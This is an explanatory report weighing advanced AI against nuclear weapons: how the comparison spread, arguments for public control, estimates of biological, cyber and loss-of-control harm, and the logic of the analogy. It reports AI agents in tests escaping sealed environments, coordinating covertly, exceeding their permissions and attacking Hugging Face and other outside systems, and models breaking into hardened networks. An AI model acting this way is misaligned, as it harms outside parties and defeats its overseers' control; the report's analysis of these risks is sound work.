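# Advanced AI and Nuclear Weapons: The Risk Comparison, Corporate Incentives and Proposed Controls

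## What does comparing AI to nuclear weapons mean?

For more than a decade, people who build, fund and regulate artificial intelligence have compared it to nuclear weapons, at first to warn about machines that nobody had yet built. By September 2026 the comparison was so common that Gibbons, in War on the Rocks, judged that it had prevailed over more than fifty others, including comparisons to electricity, the Industrial Revolution and contact with extraterrestrials. Some people who use it want a faster national AI programme, some want international inspectors, and a few want the public to own the companies. Knowing the basics of how each technology works helps explain how one comparison can serve all these aims.

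### What the two technologies are made of

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function. Engineers train it rather than writing its behaviour line by line. During training, software feeds the model huge amounts of text, images and computer code, and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called the model weights, until the outputs improve. The trained weights are stored as a computer file, and anyone with that file and enough suitable hardware can run the model, copy it or retrain it for a new purpose. Some developers publish the file for anyone to download, and their models are called open-weight models, but the companies with the strongest models mostly guard theirs.

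Training also takes a great deal of computing power, or compute. Training a leading model uses tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Few companies can make such chips and few can afford that many, so proposals to control AI often begin with the hardware.

Frontier AI means the most capable general models at a given time. A model that led the field in 2023 is now far behind and no longer counts. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Much of the nuclear comparison concerns AI that is further off, either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means human-level ability across all intellectual work, or superintelligence, which means ability beyond that of any human.

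Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. An example occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents were in a sealed computing environment, working on a task that its designers believed was impossible. According to War on the Rocks, they set up an unauthorised message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and found a weakness that let them reach the internet. Without being asked to, they then attacked the AI company Hugging Face to get the information they needed. Loss of control, which is worse, means that people can no longer correct or stop a system even after they notice what it is doing. A warhead has no aims of its own, so nuclear history offers little help with this part of the problem.

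A fission weapon depends on a rare material. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the nucleus splits and releases energy along with two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. If enough of the material comes together fast enough, the splitting multiplies through it in around a millionth of a second. The very few substances that can sustain this reaction are called fissile material. Uranium-235 makes up less than one percent of natural uranium, so a bomb-maker needs an enrichment plant to concentrate it. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a chemical plant has to separate it from the spent fuel. The quantities are small, and inspectors organise their work around 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 (Kamel, 2024, *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy*). But the plants that produce the material are large and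 expensive, and for most would-be builders getting the material is harder than getting the know-how.

### How the comparison spread

Elon Musk made an early public version of the comparison on 3 August 2014, when he recommended the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk*. In March 2018, at the South by Southwest festival in Austin, he repeated the claim without "potentially", CIO Dive reported. *Elon Musk Warns ‘AI Is Far More Dangerous Than Nukes’*, a longer account by Syrmopoulos, shows that Musk limited the remark to digital superintelligence. He thought narrow AI would lead to job losses and better weapons but would not endanger the species. He also said that nobody would let people build warheads whenever they liked, and he asked for a public body to oversee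 AI development.

The comparison reached the US Senate in May 2023, half a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. At a hearing that Kamel describes, Senator Peter Welch told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that nobody builds a nuclear reactor without a licence and that AI systems should need one too. Altman called it "a great analogy". On 22 May he and two colleagues published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which proposed "something like an IAEA", referring to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities around the world. The AI agency would inspect, audit and test any project above a set threshold of capability or compute, and could restrict how developers deployed the results. Altman and his colleagues exempted existing AI, whose risks they considered comparable to those of other internet technologies, and warned against applying the same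 standards to anything so far below the threshold.

The best-known version, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, came eight days later. It calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Angela Kane, formerly the United Nations' senior disarmament official. Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement ranks priorities but does not estimate how large or how likely the harm is. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further and described the risk itself as "on Scale with Nuclear War".

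The 2023 statement's nuclear comparison suggested restraint, but in November 2024 a US commission used one to argue for building AI faster. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, voted unanimously for a report whose first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to racing to AGI, modelled on the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. Private companies would do the building, and the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) proposes multiyear contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also proposes giving AI supplies a "DX rating", the Pentagon's top priority class, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders ahead of others. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, also called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", according to War on the Rocks.

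Amodei has made several nuclear comparisons. According to The Irish Times' *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* (2026), by January 2026 he had likened American plans to sell advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. His most quoted phrase comes from his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which was public by 10 June 2026, when Axios reported on it in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. The essay mainly compares AI at its present stage to cars, aeroplanes and medicines, and calls for a regulator modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block a model that poses unacceptable risks. Amodei adds that a time may come, perhaps fairly soon, when the strongest systems look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials" and threaten humanity as a whole, and he would hold back stricter rules until then.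 In a later passage on geopolitics he goes further, describing AI as resetting strategy between states "like nuclear weapons, but potentially even more so".

That first remark is sometimes repeated without its condition. The Romanian news site Digi24, summarising a *Foreign Affairs* analysis in *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, has Amodei describing the most powerful AI models as nuclear material fit for weapons, without the "may". Yet Musk, OpenAI's executives and Amodei all qualified their statements about danger in a similar way, and the 2023 press release was about "future AI systems". They were mostly comparing nuclear weapons with AI they expected rather than AI they already had.

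### Four claims under one comparison

Kamel distinguishes between using the analogy to present AI as a defining moment for humanity and using it to draw practical lessons from nuclear governance. A finer division is more useful because the statements above contain at least four distinct claims.

The boldest claim is that advanced AI could do as much harm as nuclear weapons, or more. Musk says this outright. The 2023 statement doesn't quite imply it, since a smaller danger can deserve as much attention as nuclear war if it is more likely or more neglected. To settle the question, one would need to know what AI systems can do, who would use them for harm, and how well defences would hold.

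Talk of a new Manhattan Project rests on a different claim, that rivals are competing for AI much as the United States raced Nazi Germany and then the Soviet Union for the bomb. This could be true even if AI turned out to be fairly harmless, because fear of coming second is enough to start a race.

Musk's remark about warheads and Amodei's about chips and North Korea both concern custody, meaning who may hold the technology, although Musk had private builders in mind and Amodei a rival state. Governments keep nuclear warheads to themselves, but in the United States private companies own and run nuclear power stations under federal licence. Anyone who wants AI custody to be "like nuclear" therefore has to say which arrangement they mean.

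Another claim is that nuclear institutions will transfer to AI, which could have its own version of the IAEA or of reactor licences. According to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he worried about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the design of the first atomic bombs and was later haunted by them. Hassabis pointed to the IAEA, answering a question about the harm and his own part in it with a point about institutions. People often switch between the claims in this way, usually without noticing.

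But any of the four claims can be true while another is false, so proving one doesn't prove the rest. AI could be as deadly as a nuclear arsenal and still escape nuclear-style inspection, because inspectors can't weigh copies of a file as they do plutonium. Reactor-style licensing might suit AI even if AI never caused anything worse than a reactor accident.

### What researchers have used it for

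*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), by Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University, surveys studies that use nuclear experience to draw lessons for AI policy. Hatz searched Scopus, Web of Science, a preprint archive and the web for journal articles, preprints and policy reports in English. The searches paired "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control", "nonproliferation" and "atoms for peace". Hatz then screened titles, abstracts and introductions, and checked reference lists for further studies.

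A work qualified if its main subject was AI risk or AI governance and if it drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. Hatz defined that domain generously, so that Cold War arms races and treaties count along with bombs and reactors. The review leaves out works that discuss the analogy without engaging enough with any nuclear case or theory. It also leaves out works that make no recommendation for AI, and works that argue only for stretching existing international law to cover particular uses such as AI-enabled weapons. Forty-three remained, and Hatz sorted them by the problem that each tries to solve:

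- Early development and governance. These studies look at the years around 1945, for instance at the physicist Leo Szilard's attempts to keep fission research secret, or at how Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security.
- International security and strategy. Here the subject is rivalry between states. One proposal adapts Cold War deterrence, so that a state bidding for AI dominance would have to expect rivals to attack its AI infrastructure.
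- International institutions and agreements, where the IAEA is the favourite model and verification, or checking that parties keep their promises, is the favourite worry.
- Domestic safety regulation. This group is relatively new. It borrows from reactor regulators, nuclear liability law and the reporting of accidents and near-misses.

Of the four claims, those about racing and institutions get most of the attention. The size of the harm serves mostly as the reason for making the comparison, and private ownership has no category of its own. Hatz also finds that scholars tend to reject the phrase "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI has uses across the economy and is not a weapon system. In this they differ somewhat from the politicians.

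The count of 43 depends on the rules for inclusion, which probably excluded critics who thought the analogy worthless and so drew no lesson from it. The collection shows well how people use the comparison, but it is weak evidence of how many think it holds. Hatz cites the critics separately and argues that an imperfect analogy can still be useful.

### The argument for public control

Ivo Daalder, in *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, gave the comparison its most direct political use in the summer of 2026. Daalder is a former US ambassador to NATO who has spent decades writing about deterrence and arms control, and he makes no claim to technical expertise. His essay moves quickly, but its reasoning fits into four steps:

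1. The people who build advanced AI rate it as dangerous on the scale of nuclear weapons. Daalder cites Amodei's essay. He also cites Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 2026 and then announced that he was leaving his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI. Tsimerman had earlier co-written a paper that classifies the ways in which AI might kill most or all of humanity. To this testimony Daalder adds events: the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic's disclosure that its own models had escaped a sealed test environment three times and attacked the systems of outside companies.
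2. Societies do not leave technology that dangerous to private firms and the market. No company may build, own or sell a nuclear weapon. Civil nuclear work goes on under inspection and licensing, and drug companies must finish years of trials before they can sell a product.
3. Competition keeps the builders from restraining themselves. Each company fears that a less careful one will overtake it, and governments hold back from regulating because they expect that Beijing will not stop when Washington does.
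4. The public should therefore control advanced AI, and perhaps own it. Daalder's suggestion, which he himself calls outlandish, is that the European Union buy Anthropic.

The first step of Daalder's argument overstates what Amodei said. Daalder first reports the remark about nuclear material correctly, as describing something that may be approaching. A few paragraphs later, Daalder describes AI as a technology that its own chief executive "calls comparably dangerous", and the closing appeal for public ownership relies on that stronger version. The argument can still work if this is corrected, but it becomes an argument about preparing for a danger, and its urgency depends on how near the danger is.

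The second step also has a gap. Nuclear weapons are owned by states, but medicines and many power reactors are privately owned under strict rules. Together, these examples support strong public control, but only the nuclear weapons example supports taking the companies over.

The third step may weaken Daalder's case for public ownership. If fear of China drives the race, a public owner would feel that fear too, and the congressional commission, a public body, recommended racing in 2024. Daalder acknowledges this kind of problem, recalling that the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, failed because it asked the only country with the bomb to give up its lead in return for a promise. He also concedes that nuclear weapons require rare material and visible industry, whereas the barriers around advanced AI "are falling by the month".

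Each premise needs evidence of its own, and the sections that follow test them in turn, starting with the size of the harm.

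## Could advanced AI do as much harm as nuclear war?

Nuclear weapons destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and researchers extrapolate from those attacks to estimate what a modern nuclear war would do. Estimates of an AI catastrophe have no such starting point, because AI has never killed people on that scale. A comparison of the two has to distinguish what people have observed from what they have inferred, and the nuclear estimates also involve a good deal of inference.

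### How researchers estimate nuclear harm

Even the death tolls of the atomic bombings of August 1945 are uncertain. American investigators in the 1940s estimated that about 70,000 people died in Hiroshima and 40,000 in Nagasaki. A re-estimate in the 1970s, led by Japanese scientists, put deaths by the end of 1945 at about 140,000 and 70,000. Nobody knew how many soldiers, conscripted labourers and evacuees were in either city when it was bombed, and the fires destroyed many of the records.

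The Hiroshima bomb released about as much energy as 15,000 tonnes of TNT. A common American submarine warhead releases about six times that. At the start of 2025, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted roughly 12,200 warheads worldwide. About 9,600 were in military stockpiles, including around 2,100 on missiles at high alert. Russia and the United States own nearly 90% of all warheads.

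Hunger could kill far more people than the explosions. The best-known estimate comes from a chain of models that Lili Xia of Rutgers University and colleagues published in the journal *Nature Food* in 2022. Burning cities send soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out. The soot dims the sun for years, and the cold, dark growing seasons cut harvests and fish catches. Xia's team calculated how many people the remaining food could keep alive if countries stopped trading it. For a war between India and Pakistan with 100 Hiroshima-sized weapons, they assumed 5 million tonnes of soot and 27 million direct deaths, and found that about 255 million more people would have no food by the end of the second year. For a war between Russia and the United States and its allies, they assumed 4,400 larger weapons, 150 million tonnes of soot and 360 million direct deaths, and found that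 more than 5 billion more people would have no food.

Those totals depend almost entirely on how much soot reaches the stratosphere. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the India-Pakistan case in 2018 and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it. Alan Robock, one of Xia's co-authors, and others replied that the Los Alamos team had modelled a suburb with too little to burn and had stopped the simulated fire too early. The bombings of Japan don't settle the dispute, since a firestorm followed in Hiroshima but not in Nagasaki. Smoke from the 2017 Canadian wildfires did rise into the stratosphere as sunlight warmed it, which supports one step in the process Xia describes but is weak evidence about how cities burn. In May 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) asked specialists whether any nuclear war would be too small to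 cause nuclear winter, and whether studying such wars might make them more likely.

The dispute over soot does not affect the number of direct deaths. Even if no soot rose, 360 million deaths would be several times the toll of the Second World War. To be as bad as a large nuclear war, advanced AI would have to do at least roughly that much harm.

### Biological attack

Disease has the clearest precedent among the ways AI could contribute to mass death. The 1918 influenza killed perhaps 50 million people, and the World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths from the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020 and 2021. The fear is that a model could guide someone who wants to start an epidemic but lacks the training. That person would have to find a model that will help, get materials, do delicate laboratory work, and produce something that spreads faster than public health authorities can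 contain it. Researchers have measured parts of the laboratory stage, but claims about everything else are inferred.

Leading models beat experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether that knowledge helps novices do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 people to have internet access without AI, and 77 to have internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The tasks, which included growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, together simulated building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody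 taught the participants how to do the tasks, and the assessors did not know who had used AI.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). AI users did better at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), though the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also got further through almost every procedure. The models often gave wrong sequences and reagents for the DNA task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

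This is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn novices into virologists, but much weaker evidence that they made no difference. Specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting contests, had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from a reduction of about a quarter to a 2.6-fold increase.

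The trial was also easier in some ways than an attack would be, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. In another way it may understate the danger, because novices often miss mistakes in a model's answers that a trained biologist can spot. The newest models in the study, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out while it was running and are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues advise against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

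### Cyber attack

Models have improved much faster on cyber tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether frontier models can take over simulated company networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest network in every completed run, without human help. The network's designers had hardened it and had not planted a way in. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI found that no model had got through an earlier, small and weakly defended network from start to finish until April, when Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

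The attack was also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The same article lists conditions that helped the models: AISI had switched off their safeguards, no human or AI team was responding to the intrusion, some Windows protections were off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports.

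Safeguards on commercial models only help while nobody can get the same abilities elsewhere. In a comparison published in 2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, by the middle of 2027 anyone will be able to download a model with cyber skills similar to GPT-6.2 Astra's and try to strip out its safeguards.

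Attackers who broke into a network would still have to reach systems on which lives depend, such as power, water or hospitals, and disable many of them for long enough to kill millions of people. Some of those systems are poorly protected. The NCSC's annual report warns of old equipment in the energy sector that was never meant to be connected to the internet. According to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*, the NCSC also expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years, probably from hostile states. In the year to August 2026 it received 1,831 reports of attacks and classed 80 as nationally significant. Those numbers are serious, but the harm was mostly disruption and expense. The cyber tests are the firmest evidence that AI has a dangerous ability, but how that ability could cause deaths on a nuclear scale is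 mostly conjecture.

### Loss of control

Unlike misuse, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face did not require a person with bad intentions. OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test. Fortune (2026) reported that they first broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure, apparently failed to find what they were looking for, and attacked Hugging Face on 9 July. A week later, Hugging Face announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and had gone to law enforcement without knowing whose agent it was. OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had meant no harm. Fortune reported that OpenAI had apparently not known about the outside breach until Hugging Face disclosed it.

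Hugging Face stopped the agents, though, and the damage was small. In a statement that August, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, concluded that detecting such behaviour afterwards will not be enough and called for real-time oversight (NCSC).

Other tests suggest the break-in was not an isolated case. During one of AISI's cyber evaluations, agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October the institute published an inquiry into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on. AISI also found that GPT-6 Astra behaved this way in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did, so newer models are not necessarily better behaved.

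The step from these incidents to catastrophe is an inference, which Amodei sets out most clearly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He grants that the break-in hurt nobody and cost little, but argues that the damage was small because the agents had limited abilities, and that their behaviour was already bad enough to cause much greater harm. In his view, a more capable swarm with the same misalignment could do catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

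For that to happen, AI abilities have to keep growing quickly, alignment has to lag behind, and defenders have to fail despite having access to similar models. The first condition has the most evidence behind it. The last is the hardest to judge, because the only defender in the July case succeeded. Damage of hundreds of billions of dollars would still be a financial loss. To cause mass death or extinction, a system would have to gain power over things people need to survive and keep it against everyone trying to take it back, and no one has observed anything close to that.

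### What forecasters have said

Because so much of the chain is unobserved, researchers have asked people to estimate probabilities. The most useful exercise for this comparison is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran in 2022. Its 80 experts and 89 superforecasters estimated several risks, argued in teams for months and revised their numbers. The tournament defined a "catastrophe" as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The expert medians below for AI and nuclear war come from specialists in each field.

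| Outcome by 2100 | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Catastrophe from nuclear war | 8% | 4% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, while the experts thought AI somewhat more likely to do so. Both groups thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause human extinction. The experts' estimates imply that an AI catastrophe would end in extinction about a quarter of the time, and a nuclear one about 7% of the time. Both groups evidently thought an AI catastrophe more likely than a nuclear one to leave no survivors.

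These forecasts predate ChatGPT, and the forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, that a model would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Models reached it in July of that year. Because the forecasters misjudged the next three years, their forecasts about 2100 deserve less trust. That doesn't show that their risk estimates were too low, since faster progress doesn't necessarily make AI more deadly.

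For *Expert Forecasts of Nuclear Risk*, the same institute later asked 110 nuclear specialists and 41 superforecasters how likely a nuclear catastrophe was by 2045. The specialists put the chance at about 5%, and the superforecasters at about 1%. A catastrophe meant at least 10 million deaths, according to the Belfer Center at Harvard. That is about an eightieth of the tournament's threshold.

A 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts drew answers from 2,778 published AI researchers. It asked about the chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which would include people surviving but permanently losing control. The median answer was 5% for three versions of the question and 10% for the fourth, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object that focusing on speculative futures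 draws attention away from discrimination, loss of privacy and other harms that AI already causes. Their objection is more about priorities than about the estimates themselves. A simpler reason to be cautious about the estimates is that building AI systems does not train people to forecast how those systems will affect civilisation.

The newest effort is more systematic. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who make forecasts every month, so that others can check the short-term forecasts before relying on the long-term ones. In 2026 the panel, superforecasters and members of the public returned to the tournament's threshold, the death of more than 10% of humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes questions about such a catastrophe from any source and about one "directly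 caused by AI". This wording leaves out a loss of control that kills no one, which AI Impacts included. It also leaves unclear whether AI "directly" causes an epidemic that a person starts with a model's help.

### Putting the numbers on one scale

Some of these forecasts run to 2045 and others to 2100, and popular discussion often uses yearly odds instead. To convert a yearly chance *p* into a chance over *n* years, take the probability of getting through every year safely and subtract it from one:

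1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A 1% chance each year becomes about a 53% chance over 75 years, and a 0.1% chance each year becomes about 7%. A risk that seems negligible in any one year can therefore be large over a lifetime, and two people who seem to disagree about a risk may only be estimating it over different lengths of time.

Applying the formula in reverse converts the nuclear specialists' 5% by 2045 into about 0.24% a year, or roughly 17% over 75 years if that rate held. The superforecasters' 1% would become about 3.5%. Yet the tournament's superforecasters gave a 4% chance to a nuclear war that killed a tenth of humanity by 2100. That is slightly more than the 3.5% for a disaster that need only be an eightieth as large, even though the larger disaster cannot be more likely. The groups and the years were different, so the forecasts don't contradict each other, but the mismatch shows how rough the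 figures are, so a gap of two or three percentage points between AI and nuclear war means very little.

The conversion also assumes that the risk is the same every year. That is a tolerable simplification for nuclear war, although the danger jumps in a crisis, but it suits AI badly. Most people who fear an AI catastrophe expect the danger to be greatest around the years when systems overtake human abilities, and perhaps to fall afterwards if those systems turn out to be controllable. An average yearly rate would understate the risk in those years and overstate it in the others.

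### A calculation that AI researchers cannot make

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might set fire to the air. A hot enough explosion could make nitrogen nuclei fuse and release more heat, which would make more nitrogen fuse, until the reaction had spread around the world. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work on the bomb, soon concluded that this would not happen. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the analysis in a 1946 Los Alamos report.

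The physicists compared the rate at which fusion would add energy to a patch of very hot air with the rate at which the patch would lose energy as radiation. The reaction could spread only if the gains exceeded the losses. To favour ignition, they deliberately assumed that nitrogen nuclei react very readily, but they still found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature they considered. They added that more work was desirable because the argument was complicated and the experimental data were limited.

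Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, emphasize that nuclear weapons are more predictable than AI. In *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, they write that engineers can calculate roughly how powerful a bomb will be before they build it and know how much fissile material sets off the reaction. AI researchers can predict fairly well how a model's average error will fall as they add compute, but they have no equation for predicting which aims a trained system will have or at what point people could no longer stop it.

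They are right about the contrast, though nuclear calculations have failed too. In 1954 American designers expected the Castle Bravo test to release the energy of about 6 million tonnes of TNT. It released 15 million because they had wrongly treated one form of lithium in the fuel as inert. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. More importantly, physics only covers what happens once a weapon goes off. Forecasts of whether leaders will start a nuclear war are matters of judgement, as forecasts of AI catastrophe are. With AI, though, the size of the disaster is also a matter of judgement.

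### Slow harm, bottlenecks and extinction

In *Today's AI Threat*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in February 2024, Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack of Stanford University argue that AI is more like nuclear winter than the sudden nuclear attack to which it is usually compared. They describe both AI and nuclear winter as uncertain cascades through systems on which everyone depends. Their examples for AI are disinformation, polarisation and synthetic media that wear away a shared sense of reality. They also warn that treating AI as an all-or-nothing threat could bring back the thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

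The warning about all-or-nothing thinking is useful, since much of the harm AI does now is gradual and would be missed by anyone looking only for sudden catastrophes. But nuclear winter is a strange comparison for anyone who wants to calm the debate. In Xia's largest scenario, famine threatens roughly fifteen times as many people as the weapons kill directly. If AI's gradual harm really resembled that, it would be worse than a sudden attack. No one has shown how polarised politics would lead to billions of deaths, so the comparison fits the gradual course of the harm better than its scale.

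Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they doubt that its new abilities will have immediate effects, because people and organisations change slowly. They think many AI executives and many of the industry's fiercest critics overlook this. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they also see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI has advanced rapidly, and open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents write AI research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers outright. This matters for loss of control, because many forecasts of sudden catastrophe assume that AI will soon automate AI research.

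*AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay with a similar argument from the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives an example of this friction. A tool for detecting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. Experiences like that make cautious institutions slow to adopt AI, which gives them time to notice mistakes.

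A hospital's caution does not hold back attackers. Criminals don't need a procurement committee's approval, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face needed nobody to adopt them. Physical bottlenecks, however, slow down attackers as well as hospitals, and the novices in the biology trial encountered them. The argument is therefore more reassuring about biological catastrophe than about cyber attacks. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they want much more spending on resilience, society's ability to absorb attacks and recover from them.

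Yudkowsky and Soares think the nuclear comparison understates the danger of advanced AI. Two of their ten reasons bear most directly on the size of the harm. Most realistic nuclear wars would leave survivors to rebuild, and a warhead does not make its own plans or resist its owner's control. They add that humanity gets only one attempt with superintelligence. Engineers can learn from a reactor accident, but a superintelligence that escaped control would leave nobody able to try again.

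The claim that superintelligence would be worse than nuclear war more or less follows if the word means a system that outthinks all of humanity and has aims of its own, because it is hard to say what would stop such a system. The incidents of 2026 support one part of the premise, that developers do not reliably control what their systems try to do. They are much weaker evidence that developers will get only one attempt. OpenAI's agents escaped in July, Hugging Face caught them within days, and the industry has had a chance to learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that such lessons come from systems weak enough to catch.

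## How closely does AI resemble nuclear weapons and other dangerous technologies?

Plutonium and smallpox can both kill on a huge scale, but a government trying to control them would look in different places, question different people and make different mistakes. Even if everyone agreed that AI could do as much harm as nuclear war, they would still have to work out which lessons from nuclear history apply to AI, which depends on how similar the two technologies are in other ways.

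### How an argument from analogy works

Someone who reasons by analogy finds a property that a familiar thing shares with an unfamiliar one, and carries a conclusion across. Written out, an argument from nuclear weapons to AI has four lines:

1. Nuclear weapons have a property, P.
2. Because they have P, some conclusion Q is true of them.
3. AI has P as well.
4. So Q is probably true of AI.

The philosopher Mary Hesse argued in the 1960s that a resemblance supports a prediction only when the shared property is causally connected to what is being predicted. Nuclear physics and AI both developed in universities, but that is no reason to expect that inspectors will be able to count AI models, since where the physics began isn't what makes warheads countable. An argument from nuclear weapons to AI also fails if nuclear weapons never had the predicted property, or if some other property of AI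 prevents it from having that property too.

Senator Welch's comparison with reactor licences partly holds. Reactors need a licence because an accident can harm people who never agreed to the risk. Advanced AI could plausibly do the same, so the reason for licensing carries over. The method of deciding who gets a licence carries over less well, because reactor regulators rely on engineers who can calculate what a plant will do when a pump fails, and AI developers can't do the equivalent for a model.

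### The two technologies side by side

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Destruction, and the threat of it | General: office work, coding, medicine, research, war, crime |
| Scarce inputs | Enriched uranium or plutonium for every weapon | Advanced chips, power and skilled staff, for training and for running many copies |
| Ease of copying | Each weapon needs its own material and manufacture | Anyone who holds the weights can copy the file |
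| Detectability | Plants are large, and materials and tests leave physical traces | Large data centres are visible, but the software inside them is not |
| Who builds it | States | Mostly private companies |
| How widely it is released | Nine states keep their weapons under guard | Companies sell access to the public, and some publish the weights |
| How well it is understood | Physicists can usually calculate the explosion in advance | Developers cannot reliably predict a new model's abilities or aims |
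| A shock like Hiroshima | August 1945 | None so far |

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, list ten similarities and ten differences in a longer chart. Counting them can't settle much, because one difference may undermine a particular conclusion even if the other nine have no bearing on it. For example, AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima, which matters a great deal when predicting whether voters will accept strict rules but hardly at all when asking whether a thief can copy a model.

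The similarities scholars cite most often are also rather loose. Hatz lists them: both technologies could transform society, came out of scientific breakthroughs, matter to military strategy and are dual-use, meaning they have both peaceful and harmful uses. Aeroplanes and industrial chemistry fit that description too. But the table exaggerates the contrast in purpose, because it compares one kind of weapon with a whole field of computing. A warhead and an AI agent built for hacking would be closer in purpose.

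### Control over materials

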